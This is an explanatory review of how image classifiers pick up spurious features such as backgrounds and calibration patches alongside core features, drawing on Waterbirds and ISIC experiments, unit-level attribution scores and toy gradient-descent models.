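# Separating spurious from generalising features inside neural networks, and whether independent component analysis can do it

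## What are spurious and core features, and how is reliance on them measured?

In machine learning, a spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the correct label in the training data but not in general. A core feature, or generalising feature, determines the label and still predicts it in new data. For example, most photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand, so a neural network trained to tell the animals apart can learn to use only the ground, which is called a shortcut. It will then tend to label a cow on a beach as a camel. A network that takes a shortcut often encodes the animal as well as the ground, so a natural repair would be to separate the two features inside the trained network. Independent component analysis (ICA), a statistical method for unmixing overlapping signals, is a candidate for doing this.

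Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal, but machine-learning researchers mostly use the word differently. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found a causal definition in only 12. The most common objection to a correlation, in 126 papers, was that it fails to generalise to unseen data. Others were that it was irrelevant to the task (104 papers), that it did harm (80) and that a person would not use it (53). Many papers raised more than one objection. A correlation can be spurious in one of these senses and not in another. For example, the moon's phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so the correlation between tide and brightness is not causal. But it is stable, and a model that predicted one from the other would do fairly well, so it is not spurious in the sense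 of failing to generalise. The generalisation definition suits the study of networks because an experimenter can test it by collecting data in which the suspect feature no longer goes with the label and measuring how accuracy changes.

### Representations, units and directions

An image classifier has two parts. The first, a feature extractor, turns the image into a list of numbers z = (z₁, …, z_d), called the representation. Each entry in the list is called a unit, or neuron. In ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network (one that slides small learned filters across the image), the list has 2,048 entries. The second part, a linear classifier, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds up the products. With two classes, the prediction depends only on whether w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d + b is positive or negative, where b is a constant.

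A direction is any weighted combination of units. A single unit is a direction with one weight of 1 and the rest 0, and the classifier's weights define another direction. A feature need not have its own unit and may instead lie along a direction that combines hundreds of them. Two features are entangled when the same unit or direction responds to both.

A network could encode the background in full without its prediction depending on it, if the final weights cancelled the background's contribution. Retraining only the last layer exploits this possibility. Accuracy figures give direct evidence about whether the prediction depends on the background, but only indirect evidence about what the representation contains.

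### Groups, and two datasets that have them

To measure dependence, researchers sort examples by label and spurious feature together. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, write the label as y, the spurious attribute as a, and the group as the pair g = (y, a). Worst-group accuracy is then

min over g of P(prediction = y | group g),

that is, the accuracy on whichever group the classifier handles worst. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all examples, so a group that makes up 1% of the data has little pull on the result, and a shortcut that fails only there costs almost nothing.

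The usual test case is Waterbirds, an artificial dataset from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background. It contains 3,518 landbirds on land, 185 landbirds on water, 55 waterbirds on land and 1,037 waterbirds on water, according to Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*. The two mismatched groups are the minority groups. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, partly because a 95:5 split would have left too few mismatched birds to measure performance on them.

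The spurious feature in the second dataset arose unintentionally. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) keeps a public archive of skin-lesion photographs, and the task is to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) report in *Interpretations are Useful* that about half of the benign images contain a colourful patch and none of the malignant ones do. The patches are colour calibration charts and have no bearing on the disease. In the version that Le and colleagues use, the training set has 6,314 benign images without a patch, 5,526 benign images with one, 1,571 malignant images without one, and no malignant images with one. They created the missing group for testing by inserting patches into 821 malignant images.

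### How large the gap is

Le and colleagues trained three convolutional networks and two vision transformers on both datasets. A vision transformer cuts the image into squares and can use information from all the others when processing each one. The figures are means over five runs.

| Network | Type | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | ISIC, average | ISIC, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
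| ResNet-18 | convolutional | 83% | 46% | 84% | 37% |
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 88% | 63% | 83% | 22% |
| ResNeXt | convolutional | 89% | 70% | 86% | 42% |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 87% | 65% | 83% | 16% |
| DeiT | transformer | 88% | 66% | 83% | 12% |

Both transformers and convolutional networks rely on spurious features. The transformers match the larger convolutional networks on Waterbirds but do worse than all of them on ISIC. Average accuracy on ISIC is nearly the same for every network, while worst-group accuracy ranges from 12% to 42%.

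The ISIC column probably overstates the shortcut somewhat. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) tested a different convolutional network more directly, by inserting a patch into malignant images and comparing the network's answers before and after. The share of malignant lesions it detected fell from 88.6% to 19.1%. Painting artificial skin over the same spot had no such effect, so the patch caused the drop, not the loss of the pixels it covered. But after they retrained the network on images with every patch erased, inserting a patch still lowered the share from 83.9% to 51.2%. A strange object evidently lowers detection somewhat even when the network could not have learned a shortcut from it.

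Nauta and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, erasing the patches from benign images. The share that the first network classified as benign fell from 99.9% to 78.8%. The network relied on the patches, but for most of these images it had enough other information to classify them correctly.

### Evidence that the network learns both

The same mixture shows up on Waterbirds. Le and colleagues varied the strength of the correlation by changing the share of each class on the mismatched background from 50% (no correlation) to 0% (no exceptions), while keeping the size of the training set fixed. They then tested ResNet-18 on the same birds against both backgrounds.

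| Minority share in training | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 98% | 84% | 83% |
| 25% | 99% | 95% | 74% | 90% |
| 5% | 99% | 78% | 46% | 91% |
| 0% | 99% | 34% | 22% | 94% |

At 50%, the background makes no difference. As exceptions become rarer, accuracy falls on the mismatched birds but stays high on the matched ones.

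The bottom row shows that both the bird and the background affect the network's answers. If the network used only the background, it would answer "landbird" equally often for both kinds of bird on land. Each such answer is right for landbirds and wrong for waterbirds, so the two accuracies on land would add up to 100%. They add up to 121%, and the two on water add up to 128%. If the network used only the bird, its accuracy on landbirds would be the same on land and on water, because the same landbirds appear on both. It is 99% on land and 34% on water, so the background has a large effect.

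Because the network still classifies some mismatched birds correctly, Le and colleagues conclude that it captures core features as well as spurious ones. The sums are stronger evidence, since a network that used only the background would also get some of those birds right when it misidentified the background. However, ResNet-18 was pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and may have learned some of its information about birds there. In the 0% condition, the background predicted the Waterbirds training labels as well as the bird did.

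A low worst-group score can reflect a hard or rare class as well as a shortcut. In the table, there is no shortcut at a 50% minority share, but waterbirds still score about 14 points below landbirds, probably because the training set has fewer of them. Comparing backgrounds within a class isolates the effect of the shortcut better. At a 5% minority share, moving a waterbird from water to land lowers the score by 45 points, and moving a landbird from land to water lowers it by 21.

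Average accuracy depends on how the groups are weighted. On the balanced test set, the 5% row averages 84%. Weighting the same four accuracies by training-group size raises the average to 96%, because the mismatched birds then count for only a twentieth of the total. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues weighted their averages this way, which is why they report 97.3% for a ResNet-50 where Le and colleagues report 88%. The two papers' worst-group figures, 60% and 63%, are close. Accuracy also has to be measured on unseen images, because the network that scored 60% on its worst test group had scored 100% on every training group, having in effect memorised the few exceptions.

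### A two-feature toy model

Real images contain far more than two features, so it helps to have a case simple enough to work out by hand. Let c be a core feature and s a spurious feature. Each takes the value +1 or −1 equally often, the two agree in 95% of examples, and the label is y = c. In Waterbirds terms, c is the bird and s is the background. The four groups have these shares:

| | s = +1 | s = −1 |
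|---|---|---|
| c = +1 | 47.5% | 2.5% |
| c = −1 | 2.5% | 47.5% |

The correlation between c and s is the mean of their product, minus the product of their means, divided by the product of their standard deviations. Both means are 0 and both standard deviations are 1, so only the mean of cs remains. That product is +1 when the features agree and −1 when they differ, which gives

correlation = 0.95 × (+1) + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9.

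In general, agreement in a fraction p of examples gives a correlation of 2p − 1. Waterbirds is close to the toy model. Its labels and backgrounds also agree in 95% of training images, but its correlation is slightly lower, at about 0.87, because landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one. In ISIC, the correlation has a magnitude of only about 0.3 because half the benign images have no patch, yet every image with a patch is benign.

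A classifier that answers with s is right 95% of the time on data like the training set, 50% of the time on a balanced test set, and never in the two minority groups. A classifier that answers with c is always right. Worst-group accuracy can miss partial reliance on s. For example, a classifier that answers with the sign of 0.6c + 0.4s agrees with c in all four groups, so its worst-group accuracy is 100%. But the size of its score drops from 1.0 to 0.2 when the features disagree, so it does rely on s, and this will cause errors once there is enough noise in c.

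Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) included noise of that kind in an earlier, richer model in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. They also used a label and a spurious attribute with values ±1, but gave the classifier 100 noisy readings of each, with much more noise in the core readings. Large models trained on this data did well on the majority groups and badly on the minority groups, as they do on real images.

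### Why one dataset cannot settle which feature is spurious

The toy data alone cannot identify c as the core feature, even though c matches the label every time and s only 95% of the time. The same table of c, s and y would result if s were drawn first, the label followed s with 5% exceptions, and someone then added c to each example as a record of the label, much as a clinic might mark a scan after the diagnosis. In new data without those marks, c would be useless, while s would still match the label 95% of the time. *ZIN* (2022), a paper on learning from data that pool several environments, proves more generally that, for a given joint distribution of inputs and labels, another process can produce the same distribution with different core and spurious features. In its example of coloured handwritten digits, shape and colour can swap roles as the core and spurious features. Knowing which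 environment each example came from can resolve the ambiguity, because a spurious correlation may change from one environment to the next.

Whether a feature is core or spurious also depends on the intended task. If the Waterbirds images were relabelled by habitat, the background would become the core feature. Even for the original task, Bell and Wang point out, the dataset's makers stipulated that the background is irrelevant. A birdwatcher would reasonably count open sea as evidence for a gull. In discussing their method for steering networks away from the ISIC patches, Rieger and colleagues say that the right reasons for a prediction depend entirely on the practitioner.

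Any technique that uses only a network's responses to one training set has the same limit. Even if it recovered c and s perfectly, someone would still have to specify which to keep.

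## Do spurious and core features share units?

If the bird and background features used separate units, we could separate them without a new method, by finding the background units and setting them to zero. If the features share units, zeroing those units also removes part of the bird feature, so we would have to look for directions other than individual units.

Most tests for shared units start from a heatmap, which shows how strongly each pixel of an image affects a given unit. Researchers compare the heatmap with a mask that marks which pixels belong to the core feature and which to the spurious one.

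### Two scores for a single unit

Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, scored each unit by how much more it responds to the bird than to the surroundings. If a_ij is the heatmap of unit i on image j, the attribution score is

A_i = mean over images j of (average of |a_ij| on bird pixels − average of |a_ij| on background pixels).

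A positive score means that a typical bird pixel affects the unit more than a typical background pixel does. The heatmaps came from Integrated Gradients, which adds up a unit's sensitivity to each pixel as the image fades in from a blank one.

The spurious score of Le and colleagues runs in the opposite direction. They made heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which for convolutional networks usually works from the last grid of features, and kept only the pixels above a threshold. The score is the share of those pixels that fall on the spurious region, averaged over N images:

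S_i = (1/N) × Σ_j (highlighted pixels inside the spurious region of image j) / (all highlighted pixels in image j).

The two scores can disagree about the same unit. If a unit's heatmap is spread evenly over a picture that is 80% background, its attribution score is a neutral 0, but its spurious score is 0.8 because the spurious score does not correct for the size of the region. The attribution score has a different weakness, which is that it measures a difference and not a ratio. A unit that averages 10 on the bird and 8 on the background scores 2, so it outranks a unit that averages 1 on the bird and 0 on the background, although only the second unit is pure.

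### Keeping only the bird-focused units

Darbinyan and colleagues used their score to choose units from three frozen networks, none of which had been trained on the Waterbirds labels, and trained only a linear classifier on top. The networks were ResNet-50, RegNetY (another convolutional network) and DINOv2 (a vision transformer that learned from images without labels). The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, with the number of units kept in brackets. The last column gives the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data with all the units, which is a rough upper bound.

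| Network | All units | Most bird-focused units | Same selection after a random rotation | Balanced data, all units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.2% | 67.7% (100) | 55.8% (300) | 82.9% |
| RegNetY | 83.5% | 88.0% (350) | 85.6% (350) | 94.1% |
| DINOv2 | 88.5% | 79.8% (100) | 76.6% (100) | 94.6% |
| DINOv2 | 88.5% | 88.6% (700) | 89.2% (700) | 94.6% |

Removing 95% of ResNet-50's units made the classifier more robust. The benefit appeared with as few as 50 units and lasted up to about 260, so the units differ in how much background information they contain, and the score detects this difference. But selecting units closed only a third of the gap between 60.2% and the ceiling. The representation contains the information needed to close the rest, and learning linear combinations of the units recovers much of it, but dropping units in this order does not.

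The rotation is a control for whether the units themselves are special. A rotation replaces the units with new perpendicular directions, each a random mixture of the old ones. It destroys nothing, since a linear classifier that sees all the new directions can compute everything it could before. The toy model shows where the harm comes in. Suppose one unit holds c and another holds s. Keeping the first unit gives a perfect classifier. After a 45-degree rotation the two directions hold

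(c + s)/√2 and (c − s)/√2.

Adding them and dividing by √2 gives back c. But the first direction has a value of 0 whenever the features disagree, which happens only in the two minority groups, so a classifier given only that direction has no information for classifying those examples.

Selecting rotated directions in ResNet-50 worked worse than using all the units. If the units were no purer than arbitrary directions, it should have worked about as well as selecting units. The two figures in the table come from different numbers of units, but Darbinyan and colleagues also found the rotated version significantly worse at equal sizes, up to 250 units. They conclude that the features are aligned with the units to a certain degree. This only compares units with random directions, and a unit can be purer than a random direction and still mix spurious and core features.

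Selecting rotated directions also raised RegNetY's accuracy, from 83.5% to 85.6%, but that difference is within the spread between runs. Some of the gain may come from giving the classifier fewer inputs. RegNetY has 7,392 units and the Waterbirds training set has only 4,795 images, so an unregularised classifier trained on every unit can easily memorise the exceptions.

In DINOv2, selection did not help. Keeping 100 units lowered accuracy by almost nine points, and keeping 700 of fewer than 800 units changed nothing, as expected. The scores of its units also varied less than ResNet-50's. Darbinyan and colleagues think this is most likely because DINOv2 has no purely spurious or purely core units. If so, a rotation has little alignment between features and units to destroy. Yet with all its units, DINOv2 has the best worst-group accuracy of the three models. Mixed units evidently do not stop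 a linear classifier from recognising the bird, and are only a problem for methods that keep some units and delete others.

### Units in a network that has learned the shortcut

Those networks had learned from other images, whereas Le and colleagues examined networks trained on the biased data itself. On ISIC, the units of ResNet-18 have spurious scores from 0.0 to 0.8. Units that score above 0.7 consistently highlight the coloured patch, and those that score below 0.2 consistently highlight the lesion. Units in the middle range highlight one or the other, depending on the image.

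The same team had described such a unit earlier in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023), which reports core-only, spurious-only and mixed units in a ResNet-50 trained on ISIC. Its example of a mixed unit highlights the centre of the lesion unless the image contains a patch, in which case it highlights the patch.

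If the high-scoring units carried most of the shortcut, removing them should remove most of its effect. The table shows the results when Le and colleagues removed these units from ResNet-18 without retraining. The last row is from a second experiment, described below.

| ResNet-18 on ISIC | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 92% | 99% | 57% | 37% |
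| Units scoring above 0.7 removed | 90% | 100% | 59% | 40% |
| Patch-encoding weights removed | 93% | 93% | 49% | 45% |

Removing the units raised worst-group accuracy from 37% to 40%. Inserting a patch into a malignant image still caused a 19-point drop, compared with 20 points before the removal, so most of the shortcut must depend on units that score below 0.7. Le and colleagues say they cannot find a complete set of spurious units because they do not know how the units interact.

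Spurious scores are lower in the transformer ViT-B/16, averaging 0.23 on ISIC and 0.14 on Waterbirds, against 0.40 and 0.45 in ResNet-18. The ViT-B/16 scores that Le and colleagues plot lie roughly between 0.1 and 0.4, and no units stand out as spurious. Le and colleagues suggest that attention, the mechanism that combines information across the image, spreads the heatmaps out. This makes sense for ISIC, where the patch is small, but not for Waterbirds, where the background usually fills more of the picture than the bird and a spread-out heatmap would score high. The Waterbirds scores may be low partly because a heatmap with nothing above the threshold counts as 0. Whatever the cause, a low score is weak evidence that a transformer's units do not respond to the background.

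Transformers may still separate spurious and core features in components larger than single units. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) describes a Waterbirds experiment that selected the ten components in each model most associated with location but not with birds. Replacing each component's output with its average over the dataset raised worst-group accuracy in every model, and average accuracy as well. However, Le and colleagues show an ISIC example in which several attention heads in one layer of ViT-B/16 connect the lesion to the coloured patch.

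### Removing the patch from the whole network

The last row of the table comes from an attempt to remove the patch feature at every depth. Le and colleagues froze ResNet-18's weights and learned an on/off switch for each one, after removing the benign images with patches from the training data. Nothing in this training favoured keeping weights that mattered only for those images. The resulting network treats images with and without a patch almost alike, and inserting a patch into a malignant image now causes a drop of 4 points instead of 20.

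But detection of malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57% to 49%. Le and colleagues infer that the part of the network that encodes the patch also holds information needed to recognise malignant lesions. If so, the features share weights inside the network as well as units at its end.

The pruned network may instead just label more images benign, but the paper's figures conflict on this. The chart and table give 93% accuracy for both benign groups, while the text gives 99%. If 99% is right, the network does label images benign more often than before, and this alone would lower its accuracy on malignant lesions. If 93% is right, accuracy rose by only one point on benign images without a patch but fell by eight on malignant ones, which is harder to explain by a general lean towards "benign".

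The reverse experiment shows that removing weights need not reduce accuracy on malignant lesions. When Le and colleagues left benign images without patches out of the training data, accuracy on that group fell from 92% to 18%, while accuracy on malignant images without patches rose from 57% to 87%. They interpret this as the removal of a component for benign lesions. However, every remaining benign image had a patch and no malignant one did, so the switches could also have favoured weights that detect patches.

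Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, give a broader reason to look beyond the last layer. They divided four kinds of network into six blocks each and trained pairs of networks side by side. In each pair, some blocks learned from data with a shortcut and the others from clean data, which allowed them to trace the rise in test error to particular blocks. No single block accounted for all of it. Early blocks contributed mostly by encoding the spurious feature. Later blocks contributed mostly by losing the core feature, measured as the error that remains after the blocks above them have been trained on clean data. Rearranging the last layer's units cannot recover information lost in earlier layers.

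### A few units that memorise exceptions

A network that memorises the minority examples in training might store them in particular units. You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, searched for such units in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. The units were channels (the outputs of single filters) at any depth. For each group, they ranked the channels by how steeply the group's error depends on them, set the top one, two or three to zero, and measured accuracy on the training images again. In a second version, they ranked the channels by the size of their weights.

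Accuracy shifted by up to 12 points in the minority groups and by about 2 at most in the majority groups. When You and colleagues removed the three channels with the largest weights, accuracy on waterbirds on land changed by 10.7 points in training and 0.3 in testing. They conclude that a few critical neurons memorise minority examples and contribute little to generalisation.

The evidence is weaker than those percentages make it look. The training set had only about 55 waterbirds on land, so 10.7 points is six images. For landbirds on water, the same removal changed test accuracy slightly more than training accuracy (2.2 points against 1.6). The network also had not memorised very much. Its training accuracy was 48% on landbirds on water and 70% on waterbirds on land, whereas the ResNet-50 of Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues reached 100% on every group. Groups with accuracies near 50% contain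 many borderline images, and any disturbance can change how the network classifies them. This cannot fully explain the result, because the test images in those groups are just as borderline and their accuracy mostly changed less.

Even if the critical neurons are real, they would store particular exceptions, such as one mallard in one bamboo forest, rather than c or s. Their existence would not show that the general bird and background features have separate units, but any separation method would have to handle these exceptions as a third kind of content.

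### Mixed units or blurred heatmaps?

A unit may get a middling spurious score because it responds to both features, or because it responds to only one and its heatmap spills over onto the other. At the usual image size, the last grid in ResNet-18 has 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels, so a patch beside a lesion can easily fall in the same cell. The score can also be too low. Le and colleagues show a unit whose heatmap follows the edge of the patch. A person would say that it detects patches, but its spurious score is low because the heatmap barely overlaps with the mask. In their 2023 paper, they did not rule out that the activation maps themselves are inaccurate.

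In *Salient ImageNet* (2021), five crowd workers looked at the five images that most activate a unit, with heatmaps, and decided whether the unit responds to the main object of a class (core) or to something else (spurious). *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended this to all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with five important units for each. Workers judged 4,370 of the 5,000 pairs of class and unit to be core and 630 to be spurious. Each pair got a single label by majority vote, so these counts cannot show how many units respond to both kinds of feature.

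Looking only at the images that activate a unit most strongly can miss a spurious feature. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, trained a network to name shapes in pictures where squares tended to be on the left. The six images that activated the "square" output most strongly were all large squares, and they showed no preference for the left. Of six images from the middle of the output's range, three were other shapes on the left. The experiment examined an output rather than a hidden unit, but the same could happen with any unit that responds strongly to one feature and weakly to another.

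One alternative needs no heatmap. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, use a selectivity index:

selectivity = ρ × (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂),

where m₁ is the unit's mean activation on the class that excites it most, m₂ is its mean on the other classes, and ρ is the fraction of that first class that activates it at all. With the labels y, the index measures selectivity for the core feature. With spurious labels in their place, it measures selectivity for the spurious one. A mixed unit scores above zero on both.

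This works only on balanced data, as the toy model shows. A pure core unit outputs 1 when c = +1 and 0 otherwise. On balanced data, its mean output is 0.5 for both s = +1 and s = −1, so its spurious selectivity is correctly 0. On the training data, which created the shortcut, the means are 0.95 and 0.05 and ρ is 0.95, so its spurious selectivity is 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.86 and the unit looks heavily mixed.

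The most direct test is to change one feature and leave the other alone. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, did this with images made by joining a handwritten digit, the spurious feature, to a photograph of an object, the core feature. They replaced one half with the same half of another image and recorded how much each unit changed. If E_core and E_spu are the changes from replacing the core and the spurious half, then

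core effect percentage = mean of E_core / (E_core + E_spu) × 100%.

A pure core unit scores 100% and a pure spurious unit 0%. In the toy model, a unit that holds 0.6c + 0.4s changes by 1.2 when c flips and by 0.8 when s flips, so it scores 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.8) = 60%.

When the digits did not predict the label, the units scored close to 100%, so the measure does not produce intermediate scores by itself. After training with the spurious correlation, many units scored around 50%. The test uses no heatmaps, so blurred heatmaps cannot explain these scores, and these units do respond to both features.

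In many convolutional networks, each final unit is the average of a feature map, a grid of values that one filter produces at different places in the image. Chew and Wang then scored single locations in these maps. The scores were often close to 0% or 100%, even where the map as a whole scored about 50%. The filter had responded to the digit in one place and to the object in another, and averaging merged the two. This would also explain the units on ISIC that switch from lesion to patch. Locations probably separate the features less cleanly in Waterbirds, where the background surrounds the bird and one grid cell often covers some of both.

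Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Complexity Matters*. They trained small networks on strings of +1s and −1s in which the core feature was a function of some entries and the spurious feature a simpler function of others. The hidden units divided into two groups. Spurious units kept their large weights on the spurious entries throughout training, and core units gradually developed large weights on the core entries. For images, where it is harder to tell what a unit responds to, they retrained the last layer twice, once to predict the core feature and once to predict the spurious one. Very few units had large weights both times.

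The string tasks make separation easy because no entry belongs to both features, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that real data may not divide so clearly. Their image result is stronger evidence, because some of it comes from the same kind of joined digit and object pictures that Chew and Wang used. But the two tests measure different things. A classifier trained to predict one feature tends to put its largest weights on the purest units available for it. Small overlap between two such classifiers therefore shows that the network has some fairly pure units for each feature, but not that the other units are pure. Chew and Wang measured all the units and found many that were not.

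## Why does training put both kinds of feature in the same units?

Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error on the training examples. If two features both help predict the label, the same step strengthens a unit's response to both. The toy model is small enough to show this exactly.

### The first step

Take a single unit that computes h = w_c·c + w_s·s, and let the network's score be f = a·h, where a is a fixed output weight. A positive score means the label +1. Under the usual logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·f)), each step changes the two weights in proportion to

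a × (average of e·y·c, average of e·y·s),

where e is the error on an example: 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If the initial weights are tiny, every score is close to 0 and every e is close to ½. The errors then make no difference to the ratio, and the step is proportional to

(average of y·c, average of y·s) = (1, 0.9).

These two numbers are the correlations of c and s with the label. After the step, the unit computes roughly c + 0.9s, so it responds to the background almost as strongly as to the bird.

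Adding more units does not separate the features, because the step differs between units only through a, which sets its size and sign. Using ReLU units, which output h when h is positive and 0 otherwise, does not separate them either. A ReLU unit learns only from the examples that activate it. It is active on exactly one of each pair of opposite inputs, such as (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), and both members of a pair contribute equally to the average, so the ratio stays at 1 to 0.9. Units can start to differ only through their initial weights. In a pretrained network these weights are not tiny, and training adds the mixture to whatever the unit already responded to.

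The unit c + 0.9s would score 1/1.9, or 53%, on Chew and Wang's core effect percentage, and many of their units scored around 50%. The match is only suggestive, because they traced much of the mixing to averaging over different places in the image.

### When the spurious feature is stronger

After this first step, the toy network classifies every example correctly. But its score is 1.9 (in arbitrary units) when the features agree and only 0.1 when they conflict, so a slightly stronger spurious feature would make it misclassify the conflicting examples. Suppose that s reaches the unit as k·s, perhaps because the background fills more of the picture than the bird. The first step becomes (1, 0.9k), and the score becomes proportional to c + 0.9k²·s, because k scales both the new weight and the input it multiplies. The network gets the conflicting examples wrong if 0.9k² is greater than 1, which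 happens once k exceeds about 1.05.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove a similar result for a more general model. They write α for the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, and β_s and β_c for the strengths of the two features. The condition is

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

In the toy model, 2α − 1 is 0.9 and k² corresponds to β_s/β_c, which gives the same threshold. When the condition holds, then for an initial period of training, averaged over random starting weights, every majority example has a loss below log 2 and every minority example has a loss above it. A network that gives both labels equal probability has a loss of log 2, so during this period the network does worse than guessing on the minority.

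Fazla and Hashemi also trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. Every few epochs, they recorded its scores for images of landbirds on land, using the full image, the bird alone and the background alone. The scores from the background settled much sooner than those from the bird.

This is good evidence that spurious features can be learned faster, but it does not show that the two features share units. The proof uses an approximation in which a network's hidden features barely change during training, and it treats the core and spurious parts as separate subnetworks. A difference in speed could also put the features in different units, if some units learned the background early and others learned the bird later. Something like this happened in the string tasks of Qiu and colleagues.

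### When only the exceptions are still wrong

The balance of forces changes as training continues. Examples in which the features agree always push the two weights in the direction (1, k), and conflicting examples push them in the direction (1, −k). Weighting each by its share of the data and its current error gives

push on w_c = 0.95·e_agree + 0.05·e_conflict

push on w_s = k × (0.95·e_agree − 0.05·e_conflict).

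The first is always positive, while the second turns negative only when the error on conflicting examples is more than 19 times the error on agreeing ones. Since no error can exceed 1, the spurious weight cannot start to fall until the error on agreeing examples falls below 1/19, or about 5%.

The table shows the toy model with k = 2, a fixed output weight of 1 and very small steps. One unit of time is how long the network takes to reach 90% on agreeing examples.

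| Stage | Time | Probability of correct label, agreeing | Probability of correct label, conflicting | Push on w_c | Push on w_s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Agreeing examples reach 90% | 1 | 90% | 26% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Spurious weight peaks | about 4 | 96% | 30% | 0.07 | 0 |
| Conflicting examples reach even odds | about 9 | 98% | 50% | 0.05 | −0.01 |

The exceptions eventually correct the unit, but by then the forces are a small fraction of their initial size. The weight on s never returns to zero in this model, although its share keeps shrinking as the weight on c grows.

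A real network may not get that far, because it can also reduce its error on the exceptions by memorising them, as the ResNet-50 trained by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues did. The errors on the exceptions are then close to zero, so training no longer reduces the spurious weight.

### Larger steps

The learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, affects how soon this correction begins. Barsbey and colleagues trained networks at different learning rates on artificial and natural datasets, including Waterbirds. In another of the datasets, Double MNIST, each image contains two handwritten digits. The left digit is the core feature, and the brighter right digit is spurious and disagrees with the label in 2.5% of training images. Higher learning rates made the networks more robust to the spurious correlation and raised their units' average selectivity for the core feature.

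Barsbey and colleagues stress the role of confident mistakes on conflicting examples, and the toy model illustrates why these mistakes may matter. With k = 2, suppose the first step is large enough to raise the probability of the correct label to 99.9% on agreeing examples. On conflicting examples, that probability drops to about 2%, so their error is near its maximum while the error on agreeing examples has almost vanished. On the next step, the push on w_s is about −0.10, and the spurious weight starts to fall. With small steps, it starts to fall much later and the push is weaker.

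A rise in selectivity averaged over all units can mean either that some units became pure or that every unit shifted a little towards the core feature. In the toy model, every unit shifts.

### Features that do not predict the label at all

In the cases described so far, a unit learns the spurious feature because that feature predicts the label. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, prove that ReLU networks also learn background features uncorrelated with the label.

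Their inputs are sums of perpendicular features. Each core feature is multiplied by the label and by a random amount between 0 and 1, and each background feature only by a random amount between 0 and 1. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. Early in training, many of these units become active for almost all examples of one class and almost none of the other. For such a unit, the push on background feature j is proportional to the average of

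(+1 for the unit's own class, −1 for the other) × (1 if the unit is active, 0 if not) × z_j,

where z_j is the amount of the feature in the example.

We can see the effect by replacing s in the toy model with a feature b that varies between 0 and 1, averages 0.5 and is unrelated to the label. A linear unit learns from both classes, which push the weight on b by +0.25 and −0.25, so the weight does not grow. A ReLU unit that is active only for its own class receives only the +0.25. The push on the weight for c is 0.5, so the unit computes something like c + 0.5b.

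Zhang and colleagues prove that in many units the combined background weights reach the same order of magnitude as the core weights, up to logarithmic factors, and that linear networks largely avoid this. The contamination does no harm on data like the training set. But if the background amounts turn negative in new data, they lower the unit's activation and can switch it off, losing the core feature too. In the toy version, a typical activation for the unit's own class would fall from 1.25 to 0.75.

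The push in the formula would be zero if b were +1 or −1 equally often, because the average of b within the active class would then be 0. Contamination therefore requires features with a nonzero average, which are common inside networks because ReLU outputs are never negative.

The evidence from deep networks is less direct than the proof. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet on small photographs padded with red pixels unrelated to the label, and pictures of its learned features showed clear colour differences. They also trained new networks to copy the representations of robust pretrained models such as CLIP, which was trained on captioned images. On datasets derived from ImageNet, the copies did about as well as the originals on familiar data but gained only about half of the originals' robustness advantage over ordinary networks. Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations cannot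 explain this, since they should affect copy and original equally. Contamination could explain it, but so could imperfect copying of rarely used parts of the representation.

Chew and Wang's control experiment seems to be evidence against this. When the digit in their joined pictures did not predict the label, units scored close to 100% for the core feature. But they measured what changes when one digit replaces another, and that replacement would not change the activation of a unit that responds equally to any digit. Their test could therefore miss this kind of contamination.

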